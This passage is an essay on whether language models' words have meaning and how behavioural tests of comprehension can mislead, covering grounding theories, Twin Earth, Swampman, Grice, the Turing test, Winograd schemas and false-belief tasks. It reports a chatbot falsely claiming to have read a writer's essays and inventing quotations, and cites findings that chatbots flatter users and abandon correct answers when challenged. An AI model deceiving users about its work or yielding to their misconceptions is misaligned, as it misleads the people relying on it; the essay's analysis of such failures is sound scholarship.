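Only referential grounding connects the word "water" to water itself. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, so we can still ask what the second representation is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five that is relevant to it. Even Harnad's own solution does not connect the word to water itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict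 the next few seconds of such a recording. The network would link "water" to the sound of a tap and the feeling of swallowing. But like a language model trained on text, it would have learned only from data that people produced.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does. A human brain also receives only signals, which come from nerves. If signals were never enough, our own word "water" would not be about water either. So something about how the signals relate to water must make them about water, and the theories below are attempts to explain what it is.

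### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Some words don't seem to need referential grounding. The word "and", for example, doesn't refer to an object. Knowing what it means is, roughly, knowing that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from "A and B". Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that if a language model has learned these relations, its representation of such a word could be as meaningful as it can be.

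Conceptual role theories extend this idea to words in general. On these theories, "water" means what it does because of its relations to other concepts: water is wet, fills lakes, puts out most fires and freezes into ice. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill applied this view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning in people also comes from how internal states relate to one another. To tell whether a model's words have meaning, we would then have to examine how its internal states are related, since we could not tell from its architecture, training data or objective. This view is close to the model account of understanding, and it gives researchers a way to investigate part of the dispute.

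The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 1975 he imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, which he called XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts when they asked for "water" and drawn the same conclusions from the word. Yet Putnam argued that the man on Earth was talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If he is right, the role of a word in someone's thinking does not determine what the word refers to.

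Putnam's case is easy to adapt to trained networks. Suppose someone on each planet trains a network on everything people there wrote before 1750. The two collections of text are identical, so if the networks start with the same weights and go through the same training steps, they will end up with the same weights. On a pure conceptual role theory, "water" means the same in both networks, but if Putnam's verdict extends to networks, the word means something different in each.

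A defender can accept this and divide meaning into conceptual role, which is in the head and shared by the doubles, and reference, which depends on their surroundings. That seems a reasonable response to Twin Earth, because neither man in 1750 seems to have failed to understand "water" in any ordinary sense. A network that had only conceptual role would still have something important to understanding.

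There is a worse problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 about theories that rely on structure alone. Let S be the set of a network's internal states and R some relation between them. Take any collection of things in the world, W, with the same number of members, and pair each state in S with a thing in W in any way you like. Write f(a) for the thing paired with state a, and define a relation on W by

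R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

W now has exactly the same structure under R′ as S has under R. W could contain liquids, but it could equally contain teaspoons, and then the "water" state would correspond to a particular teaspoon. Matching structures are so easy to find that a match can't by itself explain why a state is about water.

The usual remedy is to require that R′ be a relation that matters in the world, such as one thing dissolving in another, and not one invented to produce the match. That rules out the teaspoons. But it is still hard to see what makes the network's states stand for dissolving and freezing in particular, unless something else connects at least some of them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, and think structural similarity can contribute to referential grounding only in combination with the right causes and history.

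### Words that come from somewhere

Putnam also described an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, or even a picture of him, and Putnam concluded that it had not drawn him. If the line had spelled "WATER", the ant would not have written about water either, because a mark needs more than the shape of a word to refer to something.

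On causal theories of reference, the ant fails to refer to Churchill because it has no connection to him. In Saul Kripke's version, people introduce a name for something, and others learn it from them and pass it on. Someone later in this chain can use the name to refer to its bearer while knowing very little about the bearer, or even while having mostly false beliefs about it. Putnam thought that words for natural substances work in a similar way. People used "water" to refer to H₂O for centuries before they knew that it was H₂O, because H₂O was what they had been drinking and washing in.

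Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, applied this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argued that focusing on a model's lack of contact with things is misleading, because ordinary speakers often lack such contact too. On their view, reference depends on whether a word belongs to the right history of use. A model's "water" comes from the writing of people whose own "water" referred to water, so the model is in a much better position to refer than the ant. If so, the Twin Earth networks would refer to different things, even though every number in them is the same.

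Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about enriched uranium. Few people have encountered it, but they can think and talk about it because others have spoken and written about it. If relying on testimony doesn't stop us from referring to uranium, it shouldn't by itself stop a model from referring to water. But people learn about uranium from others after learning some words through direct contact with things, while a text-only model depends on other people for everything. Harnad thinks this difference is decisive, because someone with no directly grounded words would have nothing to build the indirect ones from. A causal theorist can reply that the model's whole vocabulary is connected to the world through the people who wrote the text, and that no particular word has to be grounded first.

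Kripke also requires that a person who receives a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is therefore not referring to the emperor. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot meet this condition, and its use of a name does not inherit a reference from earlier speakers.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the condition is wrong even for people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue has said something false about rats, even though they did not intend to use that word. Stone and Stojnić explain this with a common account of how people produce speech. An idea activates several related entries in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and later stages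 turn the most active entry into sounds. Which word the speaker has used depends on which entry was most active and where that entry came from. For example, "racket" for tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a loud noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound, so they are two different words with the same spelling.

Stone and Stojnić think something similar happens in a language model. Early in training, the model's vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary more or less at random. Lowering the loss pushes some of them in a direction that makes "serve" and "tennis" more probable nearby, and others in a direction that favours "awful" and "banging". After training, the network activates one pattern or the other when it produces the word. Presumably it also separates the "water" in a glass from the "water" in "water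 the plants". They conclude that the model, like a human speaker and unlike a gust of wind, is selecting words with a real history.

The slip of the tongue shows that a speaker need not intend the word they use. It is weaker evidence that intentions play no part, because the person who says "rats" does intend to speak English, and presumably learned "rats" in order to use it as other people do. Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, this kind of reference requires little of a speaker, so a model could refer to water, as Mandelkern and Linzen conclude it can, without understanding anything about it.

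### What training selects

A causal connection also does not explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it, but smoke from another source isn't mistaken. When a person or a model represents vodka as water, the representation is wrong, and a theory of meaning ought to explain why.

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have tried to explain meaning using the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier creatures with hearts survive and reproduce, which explains why hearts exist today. A heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function, even if it has never pumped. In the same way, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection preserved them for doing so. If such a cell fires when there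 is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, takes two conditions for referential grounding from theories of this kind. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Applied to "water", the argument goes roughly as follows:

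1. People who drink water, swim in it and boil it write about it, so the patterns in their text carry information about water.
2. Training on that text produces internal states that carry some of this information.
3. Training also works as a kind of selection. The computer keeps adjusting the weights, so internal states that help the network succeed tend to persist, and states that don't tend to disappear.
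4. If success depends on what water is really like, some states persist because they carry information about water.
5. Those states therefore have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent water when they get it wrong.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because at first success depends only on predicting text. Suppose a training page repeats the myth that the Earth's rotation makes water drain from sinks in opposite directions in the northern and southern hemispheres. At the crucial word, one network gives a probability of 0.9 to the word on the page, and another gives it 0.1. The first network's loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the second's is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The first network has the lower loss even though the myth is false, because the loss measures only how well a network predicts the page.

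This is why human feedback matters so much to Coelho Mollo and Millière. People who rate a model's answers are usually told to prefer truthful ones, so if one answer repeats the myth and another corrects it, they should choose the correction. Training then favours answers of that kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, which is still to predict the next token, from an ultimate function that it serves by doing so, such as producing true statements. A false answer about water now counts as a failure by a standard that depends on water and not just on text. The model need not be very accurate for this standard to apply. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator, and their alarm states still represent predators.

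*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that neither stage of training supplies the right kind of function. Predicting text cannot do so, because engineers could train a network in exactly the same way on an elaborate artificial language that was not about anything. Human feedback is too small a part of the process to make the difference, since models were already impressive before they received any. On this view, it would be odd if a relatively minor adjustment turned meaningless states into meaningful ones.

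The artificial language does show that predicting text is not enough by itself. But a network trained on English may have functions other than predicting text. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the heart contributes to that by pumping blood, so pumping is one of its functions. Similarly, a state inside the network might have the function of tracking what happens to water when it gets cold, because this helps to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this suggestion cautiously and mainly for board games, where a network trained only to predict legal moves seems to do so by keeping track of the position. It is less clear whether the suggestion extends to water, because text about water follows much less strict rules than a game does.

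The complaint about feedback seems weaker now than in 2024. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later stages of training have become increasingly central to what models can do. In any case, what a state was selected for needn't depend on how much the selection changed it. If a state already carried information about water and later training kept it for that reason, it may count as having been selected to carry that information.

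It is harder to say what feedback selects for. Raters reward answers they believe, so a rater who believes the myth about sinks will reward it. The model's states may therefore track human opinion about water, or whatever pleases the people asking. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that chatbots often repeat users' misconceptions and give up correct answers when challenged, as we would expect if feedback partly rewarded agreement. Philosophers have had a similar problem with frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark moving things. It is hard to say whether the frog's visual system represents flies or small, dark moving things, since in the frog's natural surroundings they were mostly the same. Truth and opinion also mostly coincide when raters are well informed, and it isn't obvious that the history of training favours either one as the description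 of what the model's states track.

Checkable tasks only partly avoid this. If an automatic checker compares the model's answer about the boiling point of water with a stored answer, it is judging the model against another piece of text, which is only as good as the person who wrote it. If the model writes code and the checker runs it, the result depends instead on what the computer does. That gives a selection theorist a reason to say that the model represents computers, but no reason to say that it represents water.

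Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. One of their examples is CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. They see nothing in this training that would give CLIP's states the function of representing the world. Another example is SayCan, in which a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so attaching the robot did not help ground it. They have little doubt, however, that grounding was achieved by an agent in a virtual world that learned the name of an unfamiliar object, a "dax", and received rewards for picking up the right one. They also point to newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training connects what the system sees and does to whether it succeeds.

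The verdict on SayCan fits their theory, but the verdict on CLIP is more debatable. A person who captions a photograph "a glass of water" has usually checked the picture, much as a rater checks an answer. If a rater's knowledge can supply a standard that depends on the world, it is unclear why a caption writer's knowledge cannot.

### Swampman and the random network

The causal and selection theories both make meaning depend on the past, which can lead to strange results. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy, and nobody notices anything wrong. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman would not mean anything by his words, not even by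 "water" when he asked for a glass of it, because he had never learned them in a situation that would give them meaning.

A computer that picked 100 billion 16-bit weights at random could, in principle, produce an exact copy of a trained language model. There are 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings, a number with about 480 billion digits, so this will never happen. If it did, the random network would answer every question about water just as the trained one does. On a selection theory, though, none of its states would represent water, because nothing selected them for anything.

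This problem does not arise for the models people use. Companies copy a trained network's weights to many computers, and although the copies were never trained themselves, they have those weights because the original was trained. On Millikan's view, functions pass down through copying, much as your heart has a function because natural selection acted on your ancestors. The random network has no training history, even indirectly.

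Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman means nothing when he asks for water. He understands "water" as well as Davidson did on the ability account, and also on the model account if the right internal structure is enough. He fails only the origin requirement, and nobody could discover this by talking to him because it makes no difference to anything he does.

Millikan and other selection theorists generally accept the odd result. They are trying to explain representation in real creatures, and they don't think intuitions about a miraculous case should decide the matter. That is a fair reply if the theory explains enough elsewhere. Its main advantage is that it explains error. If Swampman's first act were to fill a glass with vodka and call it water, the selection theorist would have to say that he had not yet made a mistake, whereas Davidson would have made one in the same situation.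 Another option is to define a state's function by what it contributes to the system now, not by its past. Swampman and the random network would then have meaningful states immediately, but we would need another way to define success for a language model.

Given the Swampman case, a defender of the ability account might doubt that a competent system's understanding lacks anything just because the system fails the origin requirement. A defender of the origin requirement can answer that a system's past determines what its words are about, even if that past adds nothing to its skill.

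### What a speaker means

Words have conventional meanings, but people also mean things by them. Paul Grice gave the classic account of speaker meaning in 1957. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if they produce it intending:

1. that an audience respond in a certain way, for example by forming a belief;
2. that the audience recognise this intention; and
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding.

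Suppose a walker tells you, "There's water in the hut." She intends you to believe it, and to believe it partly because you can see that she is trying to tell you. If she had instead left a wet bottle by the door so that you would draw your own conclusion, she would have had only the first intention, and you would have come to believe there was water without her telling you.

Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Human feedback trains a model to produce text that scores well, but the scores may not consistently favour text that conveys one particular message. If a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P, a flattering system might begin "Yes, it's" whether it then says P or Q. Forming an intention also commits a person to something and limits what they consider afterwards, while a system that picks high-scoring text may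 have no such commitment. Finally, the scores reflect what paid raters liked in general, not what the current user believes or will recognise.

These are reasons for caution, but they mostly concern what training rewards, and we can't infer from that alone what it produces. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, yet it produced people who intend to tell one another where the water is. Similarly, a network might have developed states that work like intentions because they help it produce good answers. Stone and Stojnić themselves think there are strong reasons to conclude that chatbots lack communicative intentions. In their view, such intentions are even harder to attribute to newer systems that retrieve documents and reason in steps, because the basis of the systems' choices is less transparent.

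Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot's sentences get their meaning from the history of the words and the conventions of the language, even if the chatbot doesn't intend to convey anything. If meaning required such an intention and chatbots had none, a chatbot's statement that water boils at 50 °C at sea level would have no meaning and so could not be false, which they think is the wrong conclusion. They compare this to a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. The nurse carries out a test on a patient at four o'clock and can reasonably claim to have followed instructions. The message had a meaning that the doctor did not intend to convey to her.

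### Going whole hog

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as quoted by Stone and Stojnić, holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". On this view, ChatGPT makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands because it knows, believes and wants things.

Cappelen and Dever start from how people interpret chatbots. If you ask one why your kettle has a white crust, and it explains that minerals in the water cause it and suggests vinegar, the easiest way to make sense of the answer is to suppose that the chatbot understood the question, knows about hard water and is trying to help. These attributions support one another. Cappelen and Dever think such attributions are reliable enough that philosophers should hesitate to overrule them, and that theories built around human minds should change to accommodate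 them. They also point out a system's design, training data and error signals could all connect its words to the world.

Stone and Stojnić agree that ChatGPT's sentences have their ordinary meanings, but they criticise the rest of Cappelen and Dever's account as incomplete. In their view, Cappelen and Dever do not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist in, given what is known about how it works, or exactly where Grice and his followers went wrong.

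Our readiness to interpret is also a poor guide in some cases. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions, and some users felt that they were talking to someone sympathetic. A defender of interpretation can reply that ELIZA's apparent understanding soon fails under questioning. ChatGPT's also failed in a 2025 conversation that Stone and Stojnić discuss. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked it to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading "every word", praised the essays and quoted lines that were not in them, though it had read none of them. People interpret such replies as lies or as the system's confusion about itself. To choose between these interpretations, we would need evidence of settled beliefs and aims behind the replies, and the conversation provides little. The conversation shows that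 the most natural interpretation can be badly wrong, though it is not evidence about every later system. Block's look-up machine would invite the same interpretation while having no beliefs at all.

### Meaningful output and a system that understands

If we say that ChatGPT's statement to Guinzburg about reading her essays was false, we must accept that the statement meant something, but we need not accept that ChatGPT understood it or meant anything by it. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose output we count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

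The same separation applies inside the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's states are about the world, but they explicitly do not claim that the model understands language. The cells in the visual cortex that represent edges don't understand edges. In a comment on their blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. A selection theorist could answer that the controllers' states may also have some content. A controller for a water tank might represent the water level without understanding anything.

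Reference still matters to understanding on the model account, because a state that isn't about water cannot be part of a representation of how water behaves. A system would also need to represent how water relates to cold, thirst and kettles, and to use those representations when it answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a network's states have content that does not match human concepts, because training shaped them under conditions so different from those that shaped ours. The state that is active when a model prints "water" might track a grouping of things that is useful for prediction or reward but has no word in any human language. The model could then use "water" correctly in nearly every conversation, and the printed word could have its ordinary English meaning, while the state behind it represented something slightly different.

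## Behavioural tests of language comprehension

A well-chosen question might reveal a difference between a model's concepts and ours even if ordinary conversation never did. Teachers and psychologists use such questions to find out what people understand, and researchers have put many of the same questions to language models. Scores for models from before 2025 are out of date, but they still show how a test can mislead.

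### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often quote this figure as the standard for passing, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a prediction and not part of the test. In today's standard version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time, and both claim to be human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

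Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told them little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. The longer set also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out apostrophes, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

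Playing this character, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games (73%), so interrogators chose it over the real person far more often than chance. Llama won 56%. With the short instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% and Llama 38%. Of the two baseline systems, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won 21% with the short instructions, and the 1960s program ELIZA won 23%.

The same network produced both the 36% and the 73% without learning any more English in between, so the gap is hard to explain as a difference in understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it could answer far more questions. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures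 how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence.

They also argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it must seem more human than an actual person. But if interrogators judge by style, a model with the right style can still beat real people. Even so, a system that could not follow the conversation would usually have given itself away, as ELIZA did in about three-quarters of its games. The trials support the modest conclusion that five minutes of casual conversation is too little for most people to find whatever difference there is between a model and a person.

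*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a newer trial in Finnish, where the researchers expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Guessing would produce about the same result, but with so few games, it is just possible that judges who could spot the machine two-thirds of the time would score this low.

### A test of common sense that lasted eight years

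In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for Turing's test that he thought would be easier to mark and harder to cheat on. In his best-known example, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU.

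The pairs make simple shortcuts useless. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence right and its twin wrong, so it will average 50% if the examiner chooses between them at random. Levesque also excluded sentences that common word associations would give away, such as one that asks whether a racecar or a school bus was going "so fast". People seem to answer the trophy question from what they know about objects and containers, and it was reasonable to suppose that a machine would have to do the same.

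In a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, and that the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1% a year later. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained RoBERTa further on WinoGrande, their collection of about 44,000 similar problems. Online workers wrote these problems, and an algorithm removed many that could be solved through word associations. WinoGrande was meant to be a harder test, but engineers could also use it to train their systems.

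The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in 2011, when he warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Davis later agreed. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense. They also admit that nobody had defined "simple" word association precisely enough. A person can check whether "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, but a network trained on billions of words may pick up associations that no person would notice.

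RoBERTa and later models may know about containers when they answer the trophy question, but a high score is no longer enough to show whether they do. The original schemas have also been on the web for years, so a new model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers, a problem called contamination. Keeping schemas unpublished is one of the few reliable protections, and Davis did this with another 60 he wrote for the 2016 competition.

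### Who deceived whom

Winograd schemas deliberately require knowledge of the world. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) removed as much of this requirement as they could in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. In one of their 40 items, they stated that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. They put such questions to 400 people and seven models, asking each question three times.

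Dentella and colleagues tested the models between December 2023 and February 2024. As a group, the models performed at chance. The best, GPT-4, was right 83% of the time, while people were right about 90% of the time and rarely changed their answers. Some of the models' mistakes also looked unlike human ones. When told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Google's Gemini replied that it could not tell whether Franck had been read to without more information, such as what John was reading. The researchers concluded that the models did not really understand language, and suggested that they lack an operation that combines grammar and meaning.

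Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same questions to 120 more people. Those who could look back at the sentences while answering scored 85%, and those who could not scored 73%. GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's newer o1 scored 100%. Goldberg and colleagues also noticed that 40% of the questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting, such as whether Mary was kissed if Mary kissed Alice. The expected answer was no, but people often return a kiss, and both the people and some of the weaker models made more errors on these questions. Goldberg and colleagues then re-marked the models' longer answers from the original study and judged that Dentella and colleagues had marked a quarter of them wrongly or too harshly.

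The 73% comparison favours the models, because that score comes from people who could not look back at the passage, whereas a model still has the whole passage available when it processes the question. People who could look back did slightly better than GPT-4. The result for o1 holds against either group. Since o1 is also a language model, its result is some evidence against the idea that such systems lack a necessary operation. However, the questions were already public, so contamination might have raised its score.

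Other research has tested whether the same sentences are hard for models and people. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer and then have to start again at "ran". Linguists call such sentences garden paths. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 114 of them, each paired with a simpler sentence. The model tended to write more on questions that people more often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.54 between the length of its reasoning and human accuracy. The correlation was just as strong for the simpler sentences, at −0.60, so it seems to reflect what makes questions difficult in general for both the model and people, rather than the specific misreading that garden paths cause.

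### Jam, ice cream and a transparent container

To interpret what people say, we often need to work out what they believe. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind, and they usually test for it in children with false-belief tests. In one test, a psychologist shows a child a container with a misleading label, reveals what is inside, and asks what another child who has not looked inside will think it contains. A child who names the real contents has not separated their own knowledge from the other child's.

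Michal Kosinski adapted the false-belief test for language models. In one story, a container full of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say what she loves eating, and the correct answer is jam, because she believes the label. GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's container stories, and Keller and Eisenmann report that it did about as well as six-year-old children across his false-belief tasks. James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 established tests and found that it matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony.

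We would credit a six-year-old who had these scores with some theory of mind, but the same inference is weaker for GPT-4 because its training data probably included many descriptions of these tests. Strachan's tests came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 may have memorised the answers. To guard against this, Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks. A model can't have memorised the answer to a newly written story, but it could still have learned a rule that works on all stories of this type, such as answering with whatever the label says.

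Tomer Ullman made the container transparent to separate this habit from an understanding of Anna's beliefs. Anna can now see the ice cream, so if she is delighted, she must love ice cream. GPT-3.5 instead gave a probability of 95% to the word on the label. Another team then tried a larger set of transparent-container stories, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got only 18.8% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The natural conclusion was that the earlier successes had come from the habit and that the models had no theory of mind.

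In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for where the models went wrong. They changed 14 transparent-container stories slightly in different ways and ran each version 20 times.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
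| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

Explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. GPT-4 mostly failed to infer that someone who reads the label on a transparent container also looks at its contents and recognises them. When the story included this detail, GPT-4 did about as well as on Kosinski's original stories. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that the models failed because they had never seen a transparent bag, but this fits the table only loosely, since explaining what "transparent" means did not help.

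These results count against the habit as a full explanation, because if GPT-4 had just named whatever was on the label, what Anna recognised should not have mattered. But the helpful sentence also comes close to telling the model what Anna knows, and a person with a good grasp of other minds would not need it. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than matching patterns but had a less robust theory of mind than people. They also note that the people in Strachan's study did relatively badly on the transparent container, so the failure may have been more humanlike than it looked.

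Newer models do much better on some false-belief tests. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the place where the character believed the object to be. GPT-4o often chose the object's real location or whichever container now stood where the right one had been.

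de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's variations, so that no model could have met them in training. There were 14 stories, worth a point each. GPT-5, Claude and two other models that reason before answering scored between 9 and 10 points, while Claude with its reasoning switched off scored 7. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when someone asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

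The models lost most of their points on the same four stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the right answer is obvious to anyone who pictures the scene, presumably because Adu would see the flower as he came in. Claude's answer looks a lot like the habit Ullman suspected in GPT-3.5. Still, a person reading quickly might well give the same answer, and it would help to know how often people do.

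### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a general account of how a machine could pass a good exam without understanding the subject. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and their own haiku wrong, so a question or two can expose the mistake.

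They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts possible examples into correct and incorrect ones, and write f* for the right interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A system has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes cases in which a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

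Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often language models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the writing tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and roughly 28% of the classification tasks. The researchers call this failure rate the potemkin rate. They report it as 0.55 for classification because they double the error rate on that task, so that 1 means guessing.

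They also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether it was one. A model that contradicts itself in this way seems to have no single interpretation of the concept, even a mistaken one. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence and OpenAI's o3-mini only 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another automated test, in which models wrote questions, answered them and marked their own answers. Its potemkin rate was 0.66, against 0.46 for GPT-4o. Apparently, a model can judge its own examples consistently and still be unreliable when it uses related concepts.

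All these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. It is also not certain that a definition is a keystone for people. Plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but fail to spot a case of it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, and they found that requiring correct classifications as well as a definition improved the models' later answers only modestly. The rhyming example is persuasive, but it is less obvious that people would do well at another of the tasks, deciding which psychological bias, if any, appears in a Reddit post. Without human scores for the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the potemkin rate is peculiar to machines.

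Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set is valid for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways. Their framework also allows a test to be valid for machines whose mistakes are unlike ours, as long as every way in which a model could misunderstand the concept produces at least one wrong answer in the set. Ullman's transparent container was a step towards such a test, because it revealed a mistake that the original stories could not.

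### Two ways to misread a score

It is a mistake to infer that a machine understands from a test that works only for people. A test designed for people leaves out questions that no person would get wrong, and a machine may get exactly those questions wrong. Levesque made this mistake with Winograd schemas, and anyone who concluded from Kosinski's tasks that GPT-4 had a mental age of six would be making it too.

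The opposite mistake is to infer a lack of understanding from any failure that looks strange to us. People also fail in strange ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes short problems about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the right answer. Both people and models often got one version right and another wrong, although the two versions seemed to need the same knowledge. We don't usually conclude that someone has no idea how soup cools because they get one question about soup wrong. And "it does not understand" is too crude a description of a system that can do something in most circumstances but not when a particular inference is missing, as was the case for GPT-4 with Anna.

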